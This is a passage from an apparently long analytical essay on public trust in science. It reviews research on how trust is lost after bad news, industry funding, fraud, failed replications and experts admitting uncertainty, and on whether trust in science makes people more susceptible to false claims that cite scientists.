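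All three medical associations in the table had more public confidence than the agencies' career scientists, which also counts against the idea that people simply trust individuals more than institutions. Unlike the associations, the agencies were under political control, and people often trust institutions less when they think politics influences them.

The access point most people know best is their own doctor, but trust in the agencies fell even while trust in doctors stayed high. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,904 adults in August 2026, 87% were confident in their own provider, almost the same as the 88% in September 2024. Over the same period, confidence in the CDC fell from 72% to 61%, and the share who were "very confident" in it fell from 29% to 13%. Most people encounter the CDC through the news, which Giddens also recognized as an influence on trust, and they may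 not regard their doctor as its representative.

### Trusting a process one does not understand

Most people know little about peer review or how an agency weighs evidence, so it seems odd to claim that they trust these processes. *Political polarization of trust in science* argues that people do not understand how science works and need to be taught. If so, someone who tells a pollster that she trusts science may just have a vague respect for anyone who looks like a scientist.

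Giddens's explanation strengthens this objection. He thought schools teach children to respect technical knowledge by presenting science as settled, and that only students who continue in science learn how much of it scientists dispute. Respect learned this way would survive even if reviewers approved papers without reading them.

But people can rely on something without understanding it. A passenger who could not describe a single maintenance check may still be counting on mechanics to make them, and she would stop flying if she learned that the checks had ended. The parent may assume that somebody competent checks vaccine research, which can be reasonable if she trusts people who would know. Her pediatrician can read a trial, and he has colleagues who would complain if the evidence were poor. This extends Hardwig's argument from the vaccine to the process behind it.

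Someone who trusts an agency's process because other people vouch for it depends on having chosen those people well. She will go on trusting the agency if they fail to notice that it has become unreliable, or are afraid to say so. But if they report the problem, she can respond without learning how the agency works.

A question in the February 2026 survey comes close to testing this. If the American Academy of Pediatrics and the CDC disagreed about hepatitis B vaccination for newborns, 42% of respondents would accept the Academy's advice, 11% the CDC's, and 16% neither, while 32% were not sure whom to believe. Few of those who chose between the two bodies can have compared how they review evidence. Some who chose the Academy may have reasoned that pediatricians would know, while others may just have disliked Kennedy.

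## What do industry money, fraud and failed replications do to trust?

Someone who trusts a scientific process without knowing how it works may first hear about it when it goes wrong. The psychologist Slovic (1993) expected such news to do lasting damage. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, he argued that trust is much easier to lose than to win, which researchers call the asymmetry principle.

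### Is trust easier to lose than to win?

Slovic's evidence came from about 100 people who rated 45 invented news events at a nuclear power plant. They said how much each event would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, treating each one "as though it were the only event," according to the data's archive record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports that, on a scale from −7 to 7, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by an average of 3.07.

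Slovic thought bad news is usually a clear event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is often just a day on which nothing happened. He also thought people give bad news more weight and find its sources more credible. Once people distrust someone, their distrust affects how they interpret whatever that person does next.

The comparison was not quite fair, because some of the bad events, such as employees drunk on the job, were more extreme than good ones such as managers living near the plant. Some asymmetry would also be reasonable. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1% chance of falsifying its records in any year and a badly run plant has a 20% chance. A resident thinks her plant is equally likely to be either. If she learns that it falsified its records, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence that it is well run from 50% to

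0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) = 5%.

Suppose someone is 50% confident that a plant is well run. A year without falsification raises her confidence only to 55%, but after one falsification, it would take about 14 clean years to bring her back to 50%. Her confidence recovers slowly even though she has no bias toward bad news, because clean years are weak evidence of good management when even badly run plants usually have them.

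Later tests found that the asymmetry depends on what people already think. Eiser and White describe an experiment that placed the same 12 events in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had more effect than good news for nuclear power, but good news had more effect for pharmaceuticals, which participants viewed less negatively. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news.

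*Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. People with clear opinions interpreted events to fit them. Most people opposed the food, so bad news had more effect than good news overall. But bad news also had more effect on people without a clear opinion. Prior attitudes cannot explain that result, so Slovic's claim that bad news affects trust more than good news seems to hold for the undecided.

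The effect of news on trust also depends on whether the news is about a single event or a policy, such as careful training for all employees. In a small study of nuclear power, the second reported in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005), bad events lowered trust by 1.55 points on a scale from −3 to 3, and good events raised it by only 0.83. Bad and good policies had almost equal effects, of 1.68 and 1.69 points. A policy covers many occasions, so a good policy is stronger evidence than a single good event.

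People may also react more strongly to a betrayal they experience than to one they read about. In *Vulnerability or resilience?* by Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), Chinese students chose between a certain ¥10 and letting a partner divide ¥30. The partner, actually a computer program, either split the money evenly or kept ¥22. Unfair treatment reduced students' willingness to rely on the partner again by 1.32 points on a nine-point scale, while fair treatment raised it by 0.40. In a second study, where students only received a description, good and bad information had similar effects. However, the difference in the first study was barely significant. Slovic also found the asymmetry among people who only read about events, so direct experience cannot fully explain when it appears.

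Most people have a fairly good opinion of scientists and learn about their failures from the news. On this evidence, one scandal should damage trust in scientists less than trust in the managers of a nuclear plant. Even the Chernobyl accident changed attitudes to nuclear power only modestly among people Eiser and his colleagues had surveyed shortly before it.

### Who paid for the research

A parent may learn that a vaccine's maker paid for its trial. To measure how such news affects trust, researchers describe the same study to everyone and change only the sponsor or employer. Christine Critchley did this with stem cell research in Australia in a study published in 2008. People trusted scientists less in a private setting than in a public one, partly because they thought private scientists were more self-interested and their work would benefit the public less.

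In 2017 John Besley and colleagues tested whether respectable partners could remove this suspicion. They described 15 research partnerships, covering every combination of a university, a government agency, an advocacy group and a large food company. Each participant judged one. When the food company was involved, 77% had something negative to say, compared with 28% when it was not. Adding other partners did little to help. People seem to have expected the company to influence its partners, rather than the partners to keep it honest.

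Doctors react to sponsors too, even though they can judge a trial's methods. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 American physicians read short summaries of invented drug trials. The trials varied in quality, and each summary listed a drug company, the NIH or no one as the sponsor.

The odds that the doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a very rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. But when trials were equally rigorous, the odds were about half as high if a company had funded the trial as if the NIH had. If 50% of doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about 34% would be after an equally rigorous company-funded trial.

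The doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials about as much as weak ones. This may have been sensible, because a company can leave disappointing trials unpublished, and a summary of a published trial would not show that. But it also means patients benefit less from good company-funded trials, and companies pay for many of the trials that doctors depend on.

### What a disclosure tells the reader

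Journals ask authors to disclose their funding so that readers can judge how much to trust the results. Suppose 90% of independently funded trials and 80% of company-funded trials are sound, with equal numbers of each. A reader who doesn't know the sponsor should be 85% confident that a trial is sound. If she learns that a company paid for it, she should lower her confidence to 80%.

This makes her better calibrated on average, but she now trusts every sound company trial slightly less than before and is still 80% confident in every unsound one. She learns from the disclosure how often company trials go wrong, but she would need someone to examine the data to find out whether this one did.

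Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning or expected people to discount their advice. People discounted it too little, and did worse than those who had not been told of the incentive. Scientists have less freedom to exaggerate than these advisers did, so the experiment shows how disclosure can go wrong, but not how often it does.

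A scientist may gain trust when her conclusion goes against her own interests. In general research on persuasion, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) found that people considered a speaker more trustworthy when he took an unexpected position against his own interest, but not when the position went against his group's interest. By this reasoning, a company scientist who reports that her employer's drug failed should seem more honest than one who reports success, if readers believe the result could harm her own interests.

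### When suspicion was right

Tobacco is the clearest case in which the public had good reason to distrust industry research. In January 1954 American cigarette companies announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would pay for research into smoking and health. The committee they set up funded some genuine science, but the companies used it to suggest that the dangers were still uncertain. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" in 1969.

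Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero later examined 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke is harmful. In their 1998 analysis, 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. The quality of the reviews did not explain the difference.

If an author would almost certainly have found no harm whatever the evidence, a reader learns almost nothing from that finding. A layperson who followed Goldman's advice and preferred experts without a stake in the answer would have reached the right conclusion without understanding the biology. But many of the reviews did not list their funders, so even a careful reader could miss the conflict of interest.

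The same rule would have misled people about Covid-19 vaccines. Drug companies ran the main trials, and later research by universities and health agencies confirmed that the vaccines protected people against severe illness. Both industries had a lot of money at stake, but regulators examined the vaccine data before approval, and outside researchers could soon check the results in millions of people. A parent who learns that a company paid for a trial therefore has good reason to ask whether anyone without a stake has checked it.

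### Fraud and the people who did not commit it

Fraud often does its greatest harm while people still believe it. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper in *The Lancet* suggesting that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. By 2003–04 the share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about nine in ten to eight in ten. The journal did not retract the paper until 2010, when vaccination rates were already recovering. Parents who refused the vaccine had trusted the wrong scientist, and the exposure of his fraud gave them a reason to trust other scientists again.

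People also keep some belief in a false finding after it is retracted. In a 2014 study by Tobias Greitemeyer, participants read about a psychology experiment, and some then learned that the journal had retracted the paper because the data were fabricated. Those who learned this believed the finding less than people who had not heard about the retraction, but more than people who had never read about the experiment. They had probably thought of reasons why the finding might be true, and the retraction did not refute those reasons.

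The 2009 release of thousands of emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia shows how suspicion can spread from a few people to a field. Critics said the emails showed climate scientists manipulating data. Several official inquiries found no fabrication, though some criticized the scientists for being unwilling to share information.

Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared American surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found that belief in global warming had fallen, as had trust in scientists as a source of information about it. People who had followed the Climategate story often said it had made them more doubtful. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source on the subject.

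We can't attribute the whole decline to the emails, because the United States had also gone through a recession and a fierce political argument about limiting emissions. Some people may also have blamed the emails for doubts they already had about climate science. In a Stanford University poll from June 2010, only 9% of Americans both knew about the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists were untrustworthy. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith found that online searches related to the affair fell by half about every six days.

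Scientists themselves sometimes avoid a field after a scandal. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied more than 1,100 retractions and found that after a retraction, scientists cited earlier papers on closely related subjects 5–10% less than comparable papers. The drop was larger when the retraction was for misconduct. Members of the public might spread the blame more widely because, unlike scientists, they can't assess the related papers themselves, but few studies have tested this.

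How much a fraud should lower people's trust in other scientists depends on what it reveals about the field's checks. If one scientist invents data in a field where colleagues routinely check each other, the case is mostly evidence about him. But if he publishes invented data for years without anyone noticing, it is also evidence that the checks are poor, and people should trust everyone who relies on those checks a little less.

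### What a failed replication means

*International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* (2025) describes how failed replications became a public problem for psychology. In 2011 Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. Other teams could not reproduce his findings, and many psychologists began to worry that common ways of analyzing data could produce evidence for almost anything. Around the same time, the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted inventing data.

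In 2015 a large team reported that it had repeated 100 psychology studies and replicated the results of only 39. Researchers also found low replication rates in medicine, economics and other fields, and people began to speak of a "replication crisis."

A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. The second study may have had too few participants, or may have differed from the first in a way that mattered. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of research, puts a limit on how many original findings can be false by using a formula from 1989. Scientists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one like it at most 5% of the time. If a share *D* of all the tests they run are significant, then the false share of the significant results is at most

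0.05 × (1 − *D*) / (0.95 × *D*).

The blog estimates *D* at 48% for a set of studies in which half of the replications failed. The formula then gives a maximum of 6% false findings. Even if *D* is 17%, the bottom of the estimate's range, the maximum is 26%, so false findings could explain only about half of the failures. The estimate of *D* depends on a statistical model, because nobody can count the tests that scientists ran and never published. Still, readers who conclude from a 50% failure rate that half of all findings are false are going beyond the evidence.

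### What people do when they hear about it

In a study published in 2018, Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens tested how news of failed replications affected trust in psychology among 1,129 people, most of them in Europe. One group read about replication failures in psychology, a second also read criticism of psychologists' research practices, and a third read about both and about proposed reforms. A comparison group read none of this. All three groups trusted past psychological research less than the comparison group did, but only the group that read about the reforms had less trust in future research.

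*No harm in being self-corrective* discusses three possible reasons for this odd result. Readers may have been surprised that psychologists weren't already doing what the reformers proposed. They may also have thought the reforms were too weak. Or the texts may have caused the result, because the one about reforms began with the failures while the others began with the history of psychology.

In *No Replication, no Trust?* (2020), by Wingen, Berkessel and Englich, people who read that only 39 of 100 studies had replicated trusted psychologists much less than people who read that 83% had. The researchers then tried to restore trust. They told some participants that psychologists were becoming more open about their methods and data, and others that unnoticed differences between studies might explain the failures, or that replication rates had since improved. *Public Trust in Psychology in Light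 of the Replication Crisis* (2019), their summary of the five experiments with 1,451 people in all, reports that none of these messages restored trust.

These findings may not conflict with the evidence that good policies can raise trust. Research on other kinds of broken trust suggests that greater transparency and new rules should help restore it. *The "Replication Crisis" and Trust in Psychological Science* suggests that the earlier experiments may have used texts too short to explain the reforms properly. A reader given a paragraph about "open science" may not see how it would prevent the next failure, whereas "employees are carefully trained" needs no explanation.

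It is also rational to trust psychology less after learning that 39 rather than 83 of 100 studies replicated, since a replication rate is direct evidence of reliability. New rules about sharing data don't make studies from 2008 any more reliable, either. The last failure is harder to justify, because people who believe that replication rates have risen should trust recent work more. But people may not have believed that rates had risen, since the news came from the field that had just lost their trust.

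### Broken or self-correcting

Mede, Schäfer and colleagues (2021) note in *The “replication crisis” in the public eye* that prominent news outlets often presented the 100 replications as proof that psychology is broken. Only a few, they note, reported that psychologists had tested their own field's findings and publicly identified the ones that failed.

In 2021 Yotam Ophir and Kathleen Hall Jamieson reported an experiment that compared news stories about problems in science with stories about discoveries. The stories about problems lowered Americans' trust in scientists, even when they showed scientists working on the problem. Stories that presented science as broken or in crisis damaged more beliefs about science than stories that showed scientists working on the problem.

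Most Germans chose the more favorable interpretation of failed replications when left to interpret them themselves. Mede and colleagues analyzed telephone interviews conducted in August 2018 with 1,008 people. The interviewer explained that scientists repeat studies to check them, and that some repeated studies had recently given different results. Respondents then said how much they agreed with three statements.

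| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Errors and their corrections are part of science | 80.4% |
| Replication shows that science has quality control | 65.0% |
| Failed replications show that you cannot trust science | 17.9% |

The wording probably helped, because people had just heard that replication is a normal part of research, and "a certain number" sounds much less alarming than 61 out of 100. The survey also had no comparison group, so some people who rejected the third statement may still have lost a little trust.

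Supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany (AfD) agreed more strongly than others that science cannot be trusted, by 0.76 points on a five-point scale after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. But they were no less likely to accept that errors and corrections are part of science. They may think scientists make too many mistakes, even if they correct them, or they may be using the failures to support a distrust they already had.

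The claim that science corrects itself can also be too flattering. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract Wakefield's paper, and many psychologists learned about the problems in their field only after decades of publishing. A journalist who reports a correction as a success should also say how long it took and what people did because they believed the mistake.

### Why national trust barely moved

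Jamieson told Pearson that there is "a rhetoric of science in crisis" rather than an actual crisis, and she traces that rhetoric to the reproducibility debates of the 2010s. The timing supports her. Americans' confidence in scientists rose between 2016 and 2020, just after the best-known replication failures, and the timing of its later fall fits the pandemic much better than it fits those failures. Yet the experiments consistently found that news of failed replications lowers trust.

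One reason is that few people hear about failed replications. In the German survey, more than 75% had not heard of replication failures in the field the interviewer asked about. The true figure is probably higher, because people sometimes claim to recognize things they have never heard of. In a small online survey by Anvari and Lakens, only 9.5% felt well informed about replication problems in psychology.

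News of replication failures could lower trust without surveys detecting it. If hearing about the failures lowers a person's trust by half a standard deviation, and a quarter of the population hears about them, average trust falls by an eighth of a standard deviation. That is 0.09 points on the five-point scale from the 68-country survey, which had a standard deviation of 0.70. If half of the effect has worn off by the next survey, 0.04 points remain. Two random surveys of 1,000 people each can differ by up to about 0.06 points through chance alone, so researchers would probably miss the remaining drop.

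In Germany, people who had heard the news were also more likely to have a university degree and frequent contact with science. After the researchers accounted for such differences, those who had heard it were no more likely than others to conclude that science cannot be trusted, and slightly more likely to regard errors and corrections as part of science. An experiment can give the same news to people who would not have looked for it.

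Experiments also measure something narrower than national surveys do. Anvari and Lakens asked about trust in psychological research minutes after people had read about its failures. Pollsters ask about scientists in general, and respondents may be thinking of doctors or engineers. The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Wingen and colleagues compared readers told of a 39% replication rate with readers told of an 83% rate, so some of the difference could be because the second group trusted psychologists more than they would have without any news.

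Eiser and White add that if people withdrew their trust after a single mistake, there would be hardly any left. But trust can be stable without being well calibrated. Many people kept their trust after the replication failures because they never heard about them, and people who don't know which fields have unreliable findings cannot trust those fields less than others.

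## Do experts lose trust by admitting uncertainty or error?

Scientists are well placed to tell people which findings are unreliable, but many hesitate because they fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. Advocates of openness argue that admitting doubt makes scientists look honest, which should raise trust.

These two claims are about different parts of trustworthiness. If a pediatrician tells a parent he doesn't know how long a vaccine's protection lasts, she may think he is more honest but less competent. Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic found both effects in 1995, when they gave people ranges rather than single figures for the risk from chemicals. Trust rose but ratings of expertise fell, according to *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020).

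The overall effect of admitting uncertainty or error on trust probably depends on whether it was the expert's competence or humility that people already doubted. *The relationship between trust and humility*, a systematic review, lists a study in which asking questions affected trust by changing how competent and how humble the asker seemed. Earlier doubts about either quality altered the effect.

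### Ranges and vague words

The best-known experiments on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust are in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming since 1880. The unemployment figure was 1,484,000. Some readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read only that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows average trust for all three topics, on a seven-point scale.

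| What followed the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| A range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| A vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in its source, but the vague sentence lowered both. Across four experiments with 4,249 people, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell less, by 0.03 with a range and 0.21 with a vague sentence.

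In October 2019 the researchers ran a similar test on the BBC News website. Readers of a real article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, with or without a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 participants, the range did not lower trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

Some of the loss of trust from vague words is reasonable. The range for the number of unemployed people extended about 5% either way, but someone who reads only that the figure could be "somewhat" higher or lower may imagine a much larger error.

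Giving a range reduces trust only slightly, but this is limited reassurance because people seem to notice a range without paying much attention to its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the unemployment range, readers judged the figure to be about as uncertain as before. In another experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. They trusted the figure about as much as people who saw no range, although the true fall could have been almost nothing.

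The results were similar when the numbers concerned a deadly disease. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from early in the pandemic, in which 10,519 people in 12 countries were told that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in the people who produced it. A vague statement that the figure was uncertain lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and trust in its producers by 0.12. Neither raised trust, which counts against claims that admitting uncertainty makes experts more trusted.

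### Gaps and disagreements

Scientists may also be uncertain because nobody has done the research, because experts disagree, or because later work could overturn what they now believe. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 publications, with 68 experiments and 38,947 people, and sorted the results by the kind of uncertainty. The table shows how many publications found significant effects on the whole sample. "Positive" effects include greater trust, greater belief in a message, and greater willingness to act on it.

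| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Positive effects | Negative effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise measurement | A range of 7–15 cm | 7 | 0 |
| Gap in knowledge | More research is needed | 6 | 7 |
| Knowledge may change | This is the best information at present | 2 | 1 |
| Disagreement | Experts or studies conflict | 0 | 17 |

The count of zero negative results for imprecise measurement is too favorable, since Johnson and Slovic's participants gave lower ratings of expertise. The 17 negative results for disagreement are less damaging than they look, because only four of those publications clearly reported that scientists or their message lost credibility. More often, people concluded that scientists were less certain, or became less certain themselves, which is reasonable when experts disagree. Disagreement is a stronger reason for doubt than a gap in knowledge, because it means that some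 experts think the claim is wrong.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) averaged results from 43 articles to estimate how large the effects are, which counting results cannot show. Disagreement made attitudes to a message slightly less favorable (by 0.12 standard deviations) but did not affect credibility. Admitting gaps or the limits of current knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations.

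Unlike Gustafson and Rice, Guo and colleagues found that disclosing imprecise measurement had a negative effect on attitudes (−0.15). The results may differ partly because the two teams classified vague sentences differently. Guo and colleagues counted "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as imprecise measurement, while Gustafson and Rice counted it as a gap in knowledge.

A more recent meta-analysis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), looked only at trust in the source. It combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect, and 23 of the 28 found no effect on their own. Scientists therefore have little reason to fear that one ordinary statement of doubt will ruin their reputation. But an average near zero can result from trust rising among some people and falling among others.

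### People who already doubt the claim

In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) tested their prediction that admitting uncertainty would lower trust among people whose beliefs fit the evidence and raise it among people whose beliefs conflict with the evidence. For example, someone who doubts global warming may find a climate scientist more reasonable if she admits that warming could be smaller than her best estimate.

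Some experiments that Gustafson and Rice reviewed fit this idea. Statements about scientists' uncertainty made people more accepting of genetically modified organisms, especially those who had opposed them. Ranges and probabilities in climate forecasts raised trust more among Republicans than among Democrats. However, van der Bles and colleagues found that people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration reacted similarly to uncertainty about migration figures.

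Candor therefore seems most likely to raise trust among people who suspected scientists of overstating their case. Disagreement between experts is less likely to raise their trust, because each side can choose the experts it prefers. In a 2015 study, reading that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines view them more favorably and opponents view them less favorably.

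### Humble scientists

People who see scientists as intellectually humble, meaning aware that their knowledge and beliefs might be limited or wrong, also tend to find them more trustworthy. In a survey of 298 people reported in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025), the correlation between the two perceptions was 0.62. Humility was more closely related to perceived integrity (0.62) than to perceived expertise (0.47), but both correlations were positive, so people do not generally take humility for incompetence.

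The researchers then had people read articles about an invented medical researcher. In one version a colleague said she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something," and in another that she was "not afraid to assert what she knows." Readers rated her trustworthiness at 6.43 out of 7 when she seemed humble, 6.17 when the article mentioned neither trait, and 5.62 when she seemed arrogant. The ratings for a psychologist in a similar experiment were 6.46, 5.98 and 5.33. In both experiments, arrogance lowered trust more than humility raised it.

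A third experiment measured behavior. After reading about a climate scientist who studied plant-rich diets, 36% of people asked for information about changing their diet if she seemed humble, compared with 21% if she seemed arrogant. The experiment had no neutral version, so the gap may mostly be due to arrogance putting people off.

In their last experiment, Koetke and colleagues tested a scientist's own words rather than a colleague's praise. They had 679 people read an interview in which the scientist discussed the benefits of taking a break from social media.

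| What the scientist added | Trustworthiness | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about limits | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Signs of personal humility, such as sharing credit | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

Ratings of the scientist's trustworthiness did not differ significantly between versions, perhaps because they were all so high. But people believed the research less after reading about the limits of its methods or results. Koetke and colleagues describe this as a backfire, although readers were right to believe the research less if the limits were real.

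### Admitting a mistake

Admitting an error may be harder for a scientist than admitting uncertainty. In 2016 Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme had people read a scientist's blog post about flawed research. Readers rated the blogger's integrity and benevolence higher if he disclosed the flaw himself than if another scientist pointed it out, but the admission did not protect his reputation for expertise.

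This is a good reason for scientists to disclose a flaw themselves if critics are likely to find it anyway. But the comparison does not show that a scientist who admits a flaw will be better off than one whose flaw nobody discovers.

In the experiment by Seyd and colleagues, scientists gained 12 points by always admitting when evidence did not support their past claims, and 27 points by doing high-quality work. A real admission, unlike one described in the experiment, may also make people think the work is poor. If the effects add up, a scientist whose admission turned everyone's opinion of her work from high to low would lose 15 points overall. She would gain points overall only if fewer than 44% of people (12 in 27) changed their opinion this way.

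### When advice changes

In early 2020 American health officials told the public not to wear masks, then reversed this advice in April. Good advisers change their minds when the evidence changes, but people who had taken the first advice as settled could reasonably feel misled.

In experiments during the pandemic's first year, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that Americans expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of Covid-19 deaths as a range than after seeing a single number. Kerr and colleagues found no such loss for a similar forecast in their second study, with 2,309 people in Britain. Kreps and Kriner also found that playing down uncertainty could raise support in the short term, but trust could fall if later projections contradicted the first.

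In a study by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues, people in Britain read either a confident announcement about a Covid-19 vaccine or one that admitted uncertainty. They then read that the vaccine worked less well than hoped. Trust in the government and willingness to be vaccinated fell more among those who had read the confident announcement.

This reaction can be rational. Suppose a careful expert is wrong 5% of the time when she says she is certain, and a careless one 30% of the time. A listener who thinks both types equally likely hears a confident claim and later learns that it was wrong. The probability that the expert is careful falls from 50% to

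0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 14%.

Now suppose she had said she was only 70% sure. If such claims are wrong 30% of the time for careful experts and 50% of the time for careless ones, an error lowers the probability that she is careful only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 38%. Admitting doubt protects an expert's reputation if she turns out to be wrong.

Kathleen Hall Jamieson told Pearson that American scientists lost some trust during the pandemic because they failed to say that new research would emerge and conclusions might change. That failure may explain part of the fall in trust, but Americans' confidence in other groups fell too.

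Scientists can warn people that their advice may change. Pearson cites a 2026 paper by Brian Southwell and colleagues to support the idea that information seems more trustworthy when scientists acknowledge uncertainty and changing knowledge than when they sound overconfident. Earlier results are mixed. Gustafson and Rice reviewed one study in which explaining the limits of an earthquake forecast raised trust, and another in which admitting that knowledge about vaccines had gaps and might change lowered credibility. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people that a figure for British economic output would probably be revised did not affect their trust in its source.

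Most of these experiments may underestimate the value of warning people that advice may change, because they end before it does. People have little reason to be grateful for the warning until the advice changes.

### The paradox of transparency

The philosopher Byron Hyde argued in 2025 that scientists need to be open to earn trust, but that openness can also reduce it. People trust scientists more when they hear good news about them, and less when they hear about failed experiments or conflicts of interest. Scientists could therefore raise trust by hiding bad news, or even by lying, though Hyde does not recommend this. He blames an idealized picture of science for this problem, since no real laboratory can live up to it, and wants education to replace it with a realistic one.

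Many people do seem to idealize scientists. Veldkamp, Hartgerink and colleagues found in *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* (2016) that Americans credited scientists with considerably more objectivity, integrity and open-mindedness than other highly educated people. Scientists saw an even larger difference. Hyde's remedy also has some support. In a 2012 study, people who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty about climate research than those who saw it as a search for absolute truth.

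But people can believe that scientists are more honest than other professionals without believing that they never fail. Most people in the German survey on replication accepted errors and corrections as part of science. Hyde's paradox is probably a serious problem only for people who expect near perfection.

When scientists keep people's trust by hiding their failures, that trust does not match how reliable their claims are. If a pediatrician sounds equally sure about everything, a parent cannot tell that a measles vaccine has decades of evidence behind it while a new drug has had only one small trial. The parent will rely on the drug too much, and if it harms her child, she may start to doubt the vaccine too.

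A pediatrician could do good by hiding a doubt that would frighten a mother away from a vaccine her child needs. But the pediatrician can reduce that risk without hiding anything by telling her how small the doubt is. If she hears only that "nothing is certain," she has to guess how large the doubt is.

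## Can trust in science make people easier to mislead?

Someone who trusts scientists may also believe a false claim that only looks scientific. *Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) tested this by having Americans read false articles, some of which cited scientists.

### False stories with and without scientists

In the first experiment, 532 people read an article online about the fictional "Valza Virus." The article claimed that the US government had created the virus in a laboratory and covered this up. One version cited scientists at prominent universities, whose studies supposedly proved the claim, while the other cited activists. Readers rated how credible and convincing the article was and voted on whether to email it to students in a current-events class. They also answered eight questions about their trust in science and eight about research methods.

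The second experiment repeated this with 472 people chosen to resemble the US population. In the third, 605 people read claims that genetically modified food causes tumors and that the agricultural company Monsanto had helped hide the danger. The researchers took these claims from real websites, which relied on a rodent study that a journal had since retracted.

The table shows average belief on a scale from 1 to 5. "High" and "low" trust mean one standard deviation above and below average trust.

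| Story | High trust, scientists cited | High trust, activists cited | Low trust, scientists cited | Low trust, activists cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, first experiment | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| Virus, second experiment | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| Modified food | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

Citing scientists raised belief by 0.6 to 0.9 points among people with high trust in science and made no significant difference among people with low trust. Votes to share the article followed the same pattern in two of the three experiments. High-trust readers had an estimated 78% chance of voting to share the story about modified food when it cited scientists, and 49% when it cited activists. For low-trust readers, the chance was about 90% in both cases.

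However, high-trust readers were more skeptical than low-trust readers when the article cited activists. They lost much or all of that advantage when it cited scientists, but they never believed it more than low-trust readers did. So the experiments do not show that trusting people are easier to mislead than distrustful ones, and O'Brien and colleagues call trust in science "generally protective."

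Even this protection may be partly an artifact of the questionnaire. Five of the eight trust items were critical of science, such as the claim that scientists keep their work secret. A careless person who strongly agreed with everything would score 2.5 for trust, almost exactly the low-trust level in the first experiment, and 5 for belief in the article. Some "low-trust" readers may have been agreeing with whatever they saw, which would also explain why the source made no difference to them. An attention check removed some careless people from the first two experiments, but a survey error made it unusable in the third.

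The fourth experiment tested whether reminders affected belief in the tumor story. Before reading it, some people listed three examples of people needing to think for themselves and not blindly trust what they are told. Others listed three examples of science benefiting humanity, and the rest listed three interesting landscapes. Among the 382 who passed the attention check, average belief was 3.23 after the reminder to think critically, 3.40 after the reminder about science and 3.54 after the landscapes.

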